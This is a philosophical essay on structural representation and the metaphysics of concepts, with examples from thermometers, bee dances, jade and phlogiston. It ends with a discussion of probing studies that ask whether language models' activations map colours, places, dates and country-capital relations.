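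Crickets have cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose one of these cells fires 50 times faster when there is ultrasound than when there isn't, and a drug changes this to 100 times faster. The drug has changed the relation between the cell's two states, but the cell still responds to bats as reliably as before and the cricket escapes just as often, so the cricket doesn't use that relation.

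The test can also exclude things that look like maps. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One explanation is that this arrangement saves energy by keeping the connections between cells short. If that is its only benefit, moving the cells while keeping their connections wouldn't affect what the animal can see, so the spatial arrangement wouldn't be a structural representation.

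Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction about information. A state can contain useful information in a format the rest of the brain could use and still not affect behaviour. Likewise, a relation between states can be available to a system that never uses it. This is why Shea's exploited correspondences must be ones the system uses.

The test gives different results for different users of the thermometer. A rewired heater would work just as well with a scrambled column, so the heater doesn't use the order of the heights. But a nurse might see that the column was at 37 centimetres this morning and is at 39 now, and infer that the patient's temperature has risen by two degrees. With a scrambled thermometer, she couldn't infer the change from the difference between the heights, even if each height still corresponded to its own temperature. Whether the heights are merely detector states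 or form a structural representation therefore depends on what the system does with them.

### Is using relations enough?

Artiga doubts that even the stricter definition identifies a special kind of representation. When bees learn to associate yellow with nectar, the connection between their internal states for yellow and for nectar corresponds to a connection between yellow flowers and nectar. If a child paints the flowers pink, bees may learn to associate pink with nectar, but this will stop helping them when the paint comes off. The match between the internal and external connections affects the bees' success, so their internal states meet the stricter definition, even though the mechanism may be little more than two connected detectors.

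A structural theorist can add requirements, such as Shea's condition that processing be sensitive to the relation between vehicles. Artiga's example is the theory that the brain represents yellowness and roundness as belonging to the same object when the cells for the two properties fire in synchrony and other cells respond to that synchrony. A still stricter definition could require the system to perform varied operations on its vehicles, such as adding or averaging them, or to use them offline, as rats seem to do with place cells.

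But the stricter definitions may succeed because of what they add. A system that uses its states offline can deal with things that aren't there, which is a good reason to say it has representations, whether or not it uses a structural match. The added features can also occur separately. An animal's internal clock, for instance, can keep time for days without daylight, so it is a kind of detector that works offline. Artiga concludes that structural theorists have to show either that their requirements tend to occur together in nature or that it doesn't matter if they don't.

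This is a serious objection to the claim that using a structural match makes something a clear case of representation. It does less damage to the claim that structure explains what some representations can do. A rat could remember that there is food in a particular place by keeping a detector's state active after the food was out of sight, but to plan a new route there it has to use the relations between its place cells offline. In this case, offline use and structure don't contribute separately to what the rat can do.

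### Maps as thermometers with more dimensions

Maley accepts that thermometers are structural representations and doesn't think this makes the category too broad. Shea had contrasted thermometers with maps, but Maley holds that both are analog representations and that analog and structural representation are the same thing.

In an analog representation, some magnitude of the vehicle increases or decreases with the magnitude it represents. If *m* is the function from temperatures to heights of the column, then for any temperatures *s* and *t*:

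if *s* ≤ *t*, then *m(s)* ≤ *m(t)*.

The thermometer moves in steps of one degree, so many temperatures produce the same height. For example, 20.2 °C and 20.6 °C might both give 20 centimetres. The function from temperature to height is therefore a homomorphism but not an isomorphism. The size of the steps is the thermometer's resolution.

Even if the heights were scrambled, Newman's construction would supply some relation that matches, so Maley requires the mapping to preserve the usual ordering of magnitudes. This requirement also excludes digital displays. When a digital thermometer changes from "14" to "15", its pattern of digits changes, but the new pattern isn't greater than the old one in any relevant way.

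Photographs and maps have more dimensions. In a black-and-white photograph, the shade of grey at each point corresponds to the amount of light at a point in the scene, and the positions of the points also correspond. A floor plan with a dot marked "you are here" has no shades to interpret, but it still preserves positions.

This gives a clear account of what thermometers and maps have in common and explains why resemblance between numerals is irrelevant to temperature. But some structural representations don't obviously involve magnitudes. A metro diagram may show only which stations are directly connected, with all the distances and directions wrong, and a family tree shows who is whose parent. Maley could perhaps treat the number of steps between two points as a magnitude, but that seems less natural than saying the diagram preserves a relation.

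Maley also sets aside the question of what makes something a representation, so the account doesn't answer Ramsey. A puddle gets deeper as more rain falls, but if nobody uses it to measure rainfall, it is hard to see why it should count as a representation. The account doesn't separate analog representations from detectors either, because the spring that stretches only at 100 kilograms also seems to satisfy the definition, though with very poor resolution.

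### Does a bee's dance need an isomorphism?

Ruth Millikan reaches a similar position from the semantic side by requiring representations to be isomorphic to what they represent. Her standard example is the honeybee's dance, in which the angle to the vertical corresponds to the direction of nectar relative to the sun. Rotating the dance by ten degrees changes the direction it represents by ten degrees. Millikan thinks that all representations belong to systems with correspondences like this. If she is right, every representation covered by her semantic theory is also structural in a broad sense.

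She treats isomorphism as the basic representing relation and uses function only to explain error. She also uses isomorphism to explain productivity, a system's ability to produce representations it has never produced before. For example, a bee could dance at an angle of 84 degrees even if no bee had ever done so.

Shea tests both claims with two imaginary codes for how far away the nectar is.

| Waggles in the dance | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
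|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the orderly code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled code follows no simple rule, but it also pairs each dance with exactly one distance, so it is an isomorphism too. Millikan accepts this and sets no limit on how strange an isomorphism can be.

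Suppose a bee dances two waggles when the nectar is 300 metres away. The dance is wrong if watching bees respond to two waggles by flying 150 metres, and doing so fed their ancestors when there was nectar at that distance. It is right if they and their ancestors flew 300 metres instead. Both mappings from waggles to distances are isomorphisms, so isomorphism can't settle whether the bee has made an error. Shea concludes that function alone determines content. Once function has given each dance its own content, an isomorphism follows automatically.

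Productivity does depend on the difference between the codes. Under the orderly code, a dance of six waggles would mean 50 metres even if no bee had ever danced it, because the bees' response follows a single rule. The scrambled code is just a list, so it would give six waggles no meaning in that case. The orderly code is productive because a natural relation between dances corresponds to a natural relation between distances, and the bees have a mechanism that responds to dances systematically. Isomorphism doesn't account for the difference here either, since both codes are isomorphisms.

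But Shea doesn't think the bees exploit this correspondence. A bee that watches a dance uses the information it carries about where the nectar is, and the scrambled code would serve her just as well if each dance were equally reliable. Someone who measures two routes on a map of Oxford and takes the shorter one does exploit a correspondence, because he compares distances on the paper to compare distances in the city.

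Shea seems right about a single flight in response to a familiar dance. But relations between a system's states can also help to explain how it comes to respond correctly to so many conditions. If the liquid expands evenly, someone can make an ordinary thermometer by marking the height of the column at 0 °C and 100 °C and dividing the space between them into equal parts. With a scrambled column, they would have to find the height for each of the 101 whole-degree temperatures separately. A heater connected to either thermometer would do the same thing on a cold evening, but only the orderly thermometer could give correct readings at temperatures nobody had tested.

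## Do concepts answer to the nature of things, or things to our concepts?

An evenly marked thermometer can be right about temperatures nobody has tested because temperatures already have an order for its column to follow. Perhaps concepts also follow divisions that existed before anyone thought about them. This is more plausible for some concepts than for others:

- People have carved jade for thousands of years, but the word covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which the chemist Alexis Damour distinguished in 1863.
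- Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a stuff called phlogiston, and there is no such stuff.
- There are plenty of bachelors, but only marriage customs group them together.
- The number four isn't anywhere, and it doesn't cause anyone to think about it.

### Explaining lengths before thoughts about lengths

Peacocke distinguishes three ways to explain both what something is, such as length, and what it is to think about it. A metaphysics-first account explains lengths first and uses that to explain thoughts about them. A meaning-first account explains the thoughts first and uses them to explain lengths. On a no-priority account, each explanation needs the other. Peacocke rules out only meaning-first accounts. Colour may be a no-priority case, since it is hard to say what red is without mentioning how red things look, or what it is for something to look red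 without mentioning red.

The main argument starts from the premise that the relations a person can stand in to a thing depend on what sort of thing it is. A passenger can see a station or walk into it, for example, but she can't see or walk into the number four. Having a concept of something involves standing in some relation to it that makes thoughts about it possible, so an account of the concept has to draw on an account of the thing.

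Length is one of Peacocke's worked examples. He first argues that a length is more than the set of things that have it. A rod that is one metre long could have been shorter, but the set of things that are in fact one metre long couldn't have lacked the rod, because a set has its members necessarily. Lengths also stand in ratios that don't depend on a unit, and they have effects, such as the lengths of shadows.

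He then uses these facts to explain how an animal could perceive that one stick is twice as long as another. Suppose a 10-centimetre stick makes one group of cells fire 15 times a second, and a 20-centimetre stick makes another group fire 30 times a second. Both ratios are one to two. If a further mechanism responds to the ratio of the firing rates, its state can represent the ratio of the lengths without centimetres or any other unit. This explanation mentions lengths, but the account of lengths didn't mention animals. The explanation also relies on a structural match, so a structural theorist has some reason to welcome it.

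One objection is that pressing the sticks into wax would leave two dents with the same ratio as the sticks, but the wax wouldn't perceive anything. Adding a device that responded to the ratio of the dents wouldn't obviously help. This is a good objection to the account as a complete theory of perception. But it doesn't show that explaining what lengths are requires mentioning perception, and a meaning-first theorist needs to show that.

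Sosa raises a more general problem in a 2022 review of Peacocke's book. Even if we can't account for thoughts about a thing without mentioning the thing, we may not be able to account for the thing without mentioning the thoughts either. The main argument therefore shows that metaphysics constrains a theory of content, not that it comes first. Sosa also suggests that priority may be relative, with metaphysics coming first in one respect and content in another.

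Numbers are a hard case for a metaphysics-first view because nobody interacts with them. Peacocke answers that there is nothing more to a number than how it applies to things. The number one, for example, is the number *n* such that for there to be *n* stations is for there to be a station and no other station. Thinking of a number as one requires only tacit knowledge of this condition. But, as Frege pointed out, someone can know how many things there are without thinking of a number as an object. A child might see that there are four stations without being able to think that four is even.

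### Explaining meaning first

Suppose someone threw a jade bead into a furnace three thousand years ago, and no trace or record of it remains. A realist about the past thinks the bead either was or wasn't nephrite, though nobody can ever find out. An anti-realist thinks a past fact is nothing more than the evidence for it, and so has no reason to suppose that "the bead was nephrite" is either true or false.

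Dummett (1991), in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, argues that reflecting on the past can't settle the dispute between realists and anti-realists about it. Philosophers have repeated the same arguments for centuries, and it is hard to say what they disagree about except through pictures, such as a past that is somehow still there. But the two sides differ over logic. Realists accept the law of excluded middle, "*A* or not *A*", for every statement *A*, while most anti-realists have no good reason to accept it.

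A well-known proof in mathematics shows what depends on this law. The question is whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Consider √2<sup>√2</sup>:

1. If it is rational, the answer is yes, because √2 is irrational.
2. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The result is √2<sup>√2 × √2</sup> = √2<sup>2</sup> = 2, which is rational, so the answer is again yes.

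The proof works only if √2<sup>√2</sup> has to be either rational or irrational, and it doesn't establish which. Mathematicians know from a much harder proof that the number is irrational. Constructivists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it, so they reject this argument as it stands, although they can accept its conclusion on other grounds.

Whether an argument is valid depends on what its steps mean, and Dummett holds that sentences mean what they do only because of how people use them. He therefore proposes to start by describing what people learn when they learn to use sentences of a certain kind. Understanding a mathematical sentence might require knowing what would make it true, whether or not anyone could prove it, or it might require only the ability to recognise a proof. Once we know which, we know which logic is correct, and he thinks this settles the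 metaphysical dispute "without residue".

This method gives meaning priority, but it doesn't imply that people invent the facts. Dummett leaves each dispute open and says it needs its own treatment, so a realist could still win some of them.

The examples of jade and phlogiston support different answers. People learned to recognise nephrite by its colour and toughness, which depend on what it is made of, so it is natural to start from the mineral when explaining the concept. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so an account of its nature can't come first. Yet chemists used the word in a regular way, and a theory of meaning can describe that use. Peacocke could presumably reply that chemists built the concept from concepts of things that do exist, such as burning and giving off a vapour. The case of "bachelor" is less clear. We can explain what a bachelor is without mentioning thoughts about bachelors,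 but we have to mention marriage, which exists partly because people think of one another as married.

### Recognising the same thing again

If chemists built the concept of phlogiston from other concepts, their description of phlogiston determines what would have counted as phlogiston. *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (Millikan, 1998) uses the term "descriptionism" for the view that every concept of a kind or stuff applies to whatever fits a description the thinker associates with it. The description may be a definition, a typical example or a theory.

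People's descriptions of things are often wrong. This is a problem for descriptionism, which is tempting because psychologists learn about concepts partly by asking for such descriptions. Hampton (2015), in *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle*, gives the example of people who think snakes are slimy. If everyone in a community believed this, and their concept applied only to what fitted their beliefs, it wouldn't apply to any actual snake. It would also be hard for people to disagree about snakes, the same problem that holism raised for the child and the chemist who disagreed about metals.

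Millikan thinks that our most basic concepts are of what she calls substances. A substance is anything about which we can learn something on one encounter that will hold on others, and not by coincidence. Individuals, stuffs and kinds all qualify. If Xavier knows Greek today, he will probably know it next week. If ice is slippery in one puddle, it will be slippery in another, and if one cat eats fish, others probably will. By contrast, we can't learn anything about one opaque liquid from another, except what follows from being opaque or being liquid.

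Remembering what a substance is like is useful because most of its properties don't show at any one time. Sugar tastes sweet only in the mouth, and a cat may not scratch until someone disturbs it. But knowledge about cats helps only someone who can recognise a cat again. So for Millikan, a concept of a substance is mainly an ability to recognise it under varying conditions, along with some idea of what one can find out about it. For instance, we can ask at what temperature gold melts, but not how tall it is.

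People can have an ability and still exercise it badly. Two-year-olds often say "kitty" when they see a lion. A descriptionist may conclude that their concept covers lions, but Millikan thinks they may just not be very good at recognising cats yet. She compares them to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who has partly learned to ride rather than learned to do something else. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home without his beard and she insisted that he was Uncle Albert, but that didn't make "Uncle Albert" a name for her father.

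*Unicepts* (Millikan 2025) holds that the boundaries of real kinds are the limits of reliable inductions, and that people find these boundaries instead of creating them. People can also miss a boundary. If a carver's concept of jade doesn't distinguish nephrite from jadeite, some of what he learns about one piece of jade won't hold for another. For example, if he found that a piece of nephrite had a density of about 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre, he would be wrong to expect the same of jadeite, whose density is about 3.3.

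Phlogiston does not exist, but some chemists who believed in it were still recognising a real substance. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned brightly and a mouse lived about twice as long as he expected. He called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. Nothing fits that description in the way he intended, yet he could produce the gas again and learn more about it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that Priestley was often referring to oxygen. This supports an account of "dephlogisticated air" based on recognition, even if one based on description works better for "phlogiston".

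Descriptions also account better for "bachelor". Learning that one bachelor is lonely or cooks badly tells us little about others, and a boy who thinks married men can be bachelors hasn't yet learned what the word means. Millikan doesn't claim that every concept is of a substance, and she counts some social groups, such as doctors, as real kinds because similar training makes their members alike. It is harder to say whether "four" is a concept of a substance. Once someone has proved that four is even, the result always holds, but nobody encounters the number four again and has to recognise it.

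There are also doubts about the central cases. *Different structures for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998), a commentary on Millikan's paper, argues that these concepts can't all have the same structure, because even infants distinguish objects from stuffs, and individuals such as Mama from kinds such as mice. And whenever a child meets a cat, she also meets a mammal and an animal. Eating fish generalizes from one cat to others but not to all mammals, which gives some reason to say that the child is learning about cats. But cats and mammals both support some inductions, so recognition alone doesn't determine which of them the child's concept is about, and Millikan needs her theory of function to determine it.

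### True sentences in badly chosen words

A jeweller who says "this ring is jade" may be saying something true, even though "jade" covers two different minerals. Theodore Sider, who builds on David Lewis's notion of naturalness, gives a more extreme example in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Its inhabitants ignore this boundary and draw an imaginary diagonal through the fluid. They have one word for fluid that is either red and left of the diagonal or blue and right of it, and another word for the rest.

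These people can describe every drop correctly, but they may use the same word for drops of different colours and different words for drops of the same colour. Nelson Goodman thought there is no ready-made world for a description to match, so nothing would be wrong with such words. Sider (2013), in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, disagrees. He thinks these people are missing something about their universe even when everything they say is true.

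Words that match reality's structure badly can still have clear truth conditions, because we can state those conditions in better words. "This is jade" is true if and only if this is nephrite or jadeite, and chemists can specify what atoms and bonds each of these requires. According to *Structural Indeterminacy* (Torza, 2020), Sider holds that every truth must either use only words that match reality's fundamental structure or have a truth condition in such words. For someone who thinks that only simple particles exist, for instance, "there is a table" can still be true, because it requires only that some particles have the right arrangement.

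"Phlogiston" differs from "jade" in this respect. Chemists meant it to name a basic ingredient of burnable things. They were trying to match reality's structure and failed, so their sentence "charcoal contains phlogiston" is false. People who say "bachelor" aren't trying to describe anything fundamental, so the word is useful to them even though it matches that structure badly.

Number words can also contribute to truth conditions without naming anything. "There are at least two stations" is true if and only if there is an *x* and a *y* such that both are stations and *x* is not *y*. We can express "there are exactly four stations" with a longer sentence of the same kind. This analysis doesn't cover "four is even", which seems to be about the number itself, but it shows that we can count stations without including a number among the things we count.

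These truth conditions depend on "there is", and Sider thinks this expression can match reality's structure too. He uses this to argue that disputes about what exists are real, even if the two sides mean different things by "there is", because one meaning may match better than any other. Torza replies that there might be no fact about whether an expression matches the structure. If so, on one natural way of developing Sider's theory, some disputes about what exists would still be merely verbal. This criticism affects the general metaphysics more than the case of jade, where most people would agree that "nephrite" is the better word for predicting how a stone will behave.

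### Picturing and signifying

Sider separates whether a sentence is true from how well its words match the world. In papers from the early 1960s, Wilfrid Sellars had drawn a related distinction between what words signify and what they picture.

Sellars thought that someone who says the German word "rot" means red is saying that "rot" does the same job in German as "red" does in English. He didn't think that signifying is a relation between a word and a thing, and his view is a form of conceptual role semantics. He held that truth is, roughly, a matter of what the rules of the language allow speakers to assert, so statements about numbers, duties and stations can all be true in the same sense.

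Picturing, by contrast, is a relation between two sets of natural objects: words, considered as sounds, marks or brain states, and the things around the speaker. Sellars took the idea from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. Suppose a passenger has learned to say the name of each station as her train arrives. The order of her utterances matches the order of the stations, and this match doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about meaning. Sellars also imagined a robot whose recorded states came to map its surroundings in this way as it moved.

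Only simple statements about particular things, such as "A is next to B", can picture anything. "A or C is closed" and "four is even" can't. Sellars thought that picturing explains how one language can describe the world better than another even when speakers of both follow their own rules correctly, as chemists who spoke of phlogiston often did.

This example also shows that a theory can picture the world without being true. We can translate much of the older chemistry by replacing "gives phlogiston to" with "takes oxygen from".

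| What happens | In terms of phlogiston | In terms of oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| A metal turns to powder when heated in air | The metal gives phlogiston to the air | The metal takes oxygen from the air |
| Heating the powder with charcoal restores the metal | The charcoal gives phlogiston to the powder | The charcoal takes oxygen from the powder |
| A candle goes out in a closed jar | The candle has given the air all the phlogiston it can hold | The candle has taken too much oxygen from the air |

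Every statement in the middle column is false, but their pattern matches the pattern of the true ones. Chemists relied on this match when they used charcoal to recover the metal. But the match is incomplete, because metals gain weight when they burn, which is puzzling if they give off phlogiston rather than take in oxygen. So Sellars could say that the older chemistry partly pictured burning and that the newer one pictures it better, without having to find anything that "phlogiston" refers to.

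Newman showed that matches between patterns are easy to find, so a critic may ask what makes one pattern a picture of another. Sellars answers that people train one another to respond to things with certain words, and that this training produces the regularities by which words picture things. The relation is therefore part of nature, but it usually exists because people follow rules. Richard Rorty, who accepted much of Sellars's account of meaning, thought Sellars should have given up picturing altogether, because we can't step outside every language to see how well one of them pictures the world. He is right that we can't, but it isn't clear that we need to. Chemists compared the two theories by weighing metals, which required a language, but not one that already favoured oxygen.

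### Two senses of "representation"

Huw Price makes a similar division in *Expressivism, Pragmatism and Representationalism* (2013). Something is an *e-representation* if it tracks the environment, as a fuel gauge tracks the level of petrol. It is an *i-representation* if it has the right role in a system of inference, so that people can give reasons for it, draw conclusions from it and contradict it. Price thinks philosophers have confused these two notions by expecting a single relation to explain both.

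Price compares the usual approach to a children's sticker book, in which each sticker belongs on a matching outline in a picture. Philosophers who take this approach look for a part of the world that matches each statement. They can easily find one for "the station is closed", but not for "four is even" or "lying is wrong". Price proposes that they stop looking. "Four is even" is an i-representation because mathematicians can prove it and use it to prove other things. We can explain why people need number words by describing how they count and calculate with them, without supposing that the words track numbers.

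In this theory, tracking explains how creatures and instruments cope with their surroundings, and inferential role explains what makes a statement a statement. Price's tracking is a looser relation than Sellars's picturing. A fuel warning light with only two states can track, although it has no arrangement of parts that could picture anything. The four concepts show this difference and others.

| Concept | Millikan: is there a substance to recognise? | Sider: does it match reality's structure well? | Sellars: can simple sentences with it picture things? | Price: does its use track anything? |
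|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade | Two, which people run together | Not as well as "nephrite" | Yes, without much detail | Yes, the presence of either mineral |
| Phlogiston | No | No | In part, with the translation above | Yes, the movement of oxygen |
| Bachelor | Hardly | No | Doubtful, since marriage depends on rules | Yes, whether men are married |
| Four | Not one that anyone encounters | Disputed | "Four is even" can't | "Four is even" doesn't, but "there are four marks" can |

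Most of these answers apply the theories to new cases, and the theories' defenders might dispute some of them. But a word can clearly track something that isn't a natural kind. A town clerk with good records may apply "bachelor" more reliably than most jewellers apply "nephrite". A word's use can also track something its users have never thought of, as "phlogiston" did.

Simon Blackburn objects that Price goes too far in separating the meaning of statements from what they are about. We have to mention trees to explain why people talk about them, because people see trees, climb them and walk into them. But we may be able to explain why people talk about right and wrong by mentioning only their attitudes and their need to cooperate. Blackburn thinks this difference is important. Price can accept it and say that talk of trees involves tracking while moral talk doesn't, but he denies that tracking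 gives statements about trees a special kind of content.

That reply is consistent but incomplete. When chemists found that the word "jade" had been tracking two minerals, they introduced new words with different inferential roles, and jewellers learned to ask which mineral a stone was. So learning what a word tracks can give people a reason to change what they infer with it, and a theory with two notions of representation has to explain how.

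## What do structural matches in language models show?

A language model trained only on text can learn how people use the word "jade", and what they infer from it, without ever encountering a stone. Researchers have found patterns of activity in such models that match the similarities between colours, the positions of cities and the order of historical events. These matches may not show that the models represent colours, cities or events. One reason for caution is Newman's argument that matches are easy to find. Another, specific to language models, is that the text they learn from already reflects the world.

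### Reading a network with a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, a token has a pattern of activity, represented as a list of numbers. In the smallest version of Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 numbers, so each pattern is a point in an activation space with 4,096 dimensions.

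A probe is a small model that predicts some property from these points. To look for latitude, a researcher gives the language model thousands of place names, records the activity that each name produces, and fits a formula to the results. In a linear probe, the formula multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. With only two numbers, for example, it might be:

latitude = 60 × (first number) − 20 × (second number).

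If "London" produced the activity (0.9, 0.1), this probe would put London at 52 degrees north. The researcher then tests the formula on names not used to fit it. The usual score is *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if every prediction is correct and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average latitude.

When a linear probe for latitude works well, a direction in activation space orders places roughly by latitude, which is an approximate structural match. But the researcher picked latitude and fitted the probe's weights to it, and the language model itself may not use that direction.

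### Colours, places and capitals

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether text-trained models arrange colour words in the way that human vision arranges colours. They tested three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on 18 common colour words. They represented human colour vision with CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. In an existing study, 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and the researchers used these names to give each word an average position in that space.

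Abdou and colleagues then put the words into sentences about objects that can be almost any colour, such as skirts, and recorded the models' activity. For each model, they compared the similarities between pairs of words with the similarities between the corresponding colours. Shepard and Chipman had compared people's judgements of the shapes of American states in much the same way.

Abdou and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences, so about 62 per cent of the comparisons had the same result in the model as in vision. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant. But fastText, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, scored 0.23. Language models did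 better in some other set-ups, and larger versions of BERT did better than smaller ones, but much of the match could already be obtained from which words occur near colour words.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the models, then fitted linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death from the activity at the last token of the name. For the largest model, *R*<sup>2</sup> was 0.911 for coordinates and 0.835 for year of death. More complex probes hardly did better. For places within New York City, *R*<sup>2</sup> was only 0.359.

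Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could score well even if the model had no map. The model might record only which country each place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are and puts every place at the centre of its country. The map would then be in the probe. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the fitting and used the probe to locate places there. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. For the largest model, the error was about 7 per cent when the probe had been fitted on other places in the same country and 16 per cent when it hadn't. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

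The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right position relative to others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own geography and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees. They also warned that being able to read a property off a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In a further experiment, they fixed a single neuron's activity at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, film or book. This shows that one neuron's activity affects the model's output, but not that the whole arrangement of dates does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) goes further, arguing that the clear organisation of places and events suggests the representations "go beyond mere statistical associations".

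The evidence of use is more direct for the relation between a country and its capital. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT2-Medium, a small model by current standards. They asked it for the capital of Poland and checked which word the activity at each layer would produce if processing stopped there. At layer 18 the word was "Poland". At layer 19 one component of the network added a vector (a list of numbers) to the activity, and the word became "Warsaw".

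The same vector worked for other countries. To see how this is possible, suppose there are only two dimensions, with France at (2, 1) and Poland at (5, 2). Adding (1, 3) to each gives (3, 4) and (6, 5), which could be the points for Paris and Warsaw. The relation between a country and its capital would then correspond to a fixed step between their points.

To check that the vector had this effect by itself, Merullo and colleagues gave the model a repeated string of unrelated words that included "China", so that it was about to produce "China" again. When they inserted the vector from the question about Poland, the model produced "Beijing" instead. Across all the countries and territories tested, the right capital became the top word in 21.3 per cent of cases, and its typical rank rose from about tenth to third. The model wrongly answered "Vienna" for Armenia, and in about 37 per cent of cases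 the vector had no real effect.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar effect in a larger model, GPT-J. Adding a country-to-capital vector made GPT-J continue an ordinary sentence about a visit to Belarus with "Minsk". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) had already reported the regularity in a different kind of model, one that gives each word a fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a vector close to the one for "Rome".

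### How much of the match is in the words?

Fixed word vectors are also a good comparison for the results about places and dates. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with three published sets of these vectors, including fastText. No network processed the names. For names of several words, he averaged the word vectors, so word order made no difference.

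| Source of the numbers | *R*<sup>2</sup> for place coordinates | *R*<sup>2</sup> for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.881 | 0.785 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.911 | 0.835 |

The word vectors do well because people write in similar terms about places that are near each other and about people from the same period. Articles about Lyon and Marseille both mention French institutions and food, and articles about two Victorian politicians share the vocabulary of their time. A probe can use these associations to estimate a location or a date.

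Llama-2 is clearly better, but Barenholtz found that most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, neither the language models nor the word vectors ordered places or people well. Averaged vectors also can't distinguish people or places that share a name. When Barenholtz used vectors for particular Wikipedia articles, they predicted years of death as well as the smallest Llama-2 model did.

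The same problem affects claims about recent models. Barenholtz describes a 2026 study in which Sofroniew and colleagues used activity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict which emotion a character was feeling in stories whose writer had been told never to name the emotion. Barenholtz tried word vectors on another researcher's similarly generated stories, which covered 12 emotions. When one story about a given emotion was compared with one about a different emotion, the vectors scored the first story higher for the given emotion about 84 to 88 per cent of the time. Leaving out the word "grief" therefore doesn't remove the other words that go with grief. However, Sofroniew and colleagues also reported that these patterns of activity affect the model's behaviour, and Barenholtz accepts that word vectors have no bearing on that evidence.

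These results raise a difficulty for a strongly structuralist theory. If a structural match were enough for representation, a table of word averages would represent the globe even if no system used it. The results don't show that Llama-2 relies only on word associations, because two systems can match the same thing for different reasons.

A map helps with places nobody has described, which is one reason to want more than associations. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this on three recent models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Before any extra training, the first two described locations less accurately than a baseline that picked descriptions at random, and Gemma was only slightly better. The scoring rewarded similarity to the listings'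 own descriptions, so it may have missed some of what the models knew. Even so, a model can evidently have a rough map of the world without having a useful map of a neighbourhood.

Chu and colleagues then trained the models on descriptions from some parts of each city. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of the locations they had trained on, while models that received each location as a point in a continuous space were better at describing areas left out of the training. This makes sense, because 33.99 and 34.01 are close as numbers but have different digits. As with the evenly marked thermometer, an orderly code helps with new cases. But Chu and colleagues supplied that order themselves, so the result is stronger evidence about how structure can help a model than about whether models acquire it from text.

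### Which match does the model use?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes one islander's place without the other noticing. It may reply suitably to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal with one.

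Structural theorists can answer that a representation doesn't need direct contact with what it represents, as long as the structures match. But Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match with the world may be only a side effect of a match with the statistics of words.

This is because structure-preserving maps combine. Suppose *f* maps a model's patterns of activity to place names, with nearby patterns going to names that writers use in similar contexts. Suppose *g* maps those names to places, with names used in similar contexts going to nearby places. Applying *f* and then *g* takes nearby patterns to nearby places. The model then matches the globe even if only its match with word use helps it perform its task.

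To find out what the model represents, we therefore need to know which match it exploits, in Shea's sense. For capitals, we already have part of the evidence, since adding the vector changes the model's answer. Williams speculates that a model might even compute the step from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". But even if a model is sensitive to a step in activation space, the step could stand for the relation between a country and its capital or for a relation between two groups of words.

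Williams proposes to change the two matches separately, which is possible only if they differ somewhere. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust the activity at one layer to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and in another experiment adjust it to fit the pattern of words that occur together. If the first change improved the model's performance more, that would suggest the model was exploiting the match with the world.

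This is a sensible test, but its result would depend on which word statistics we include. Writers may mention Sydney more often than Canberra, but they usually write "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is". As we include more of these longer patterns, the word statistics come closer to the facts about capitals, and it becomes harder to change one match without changing the other.

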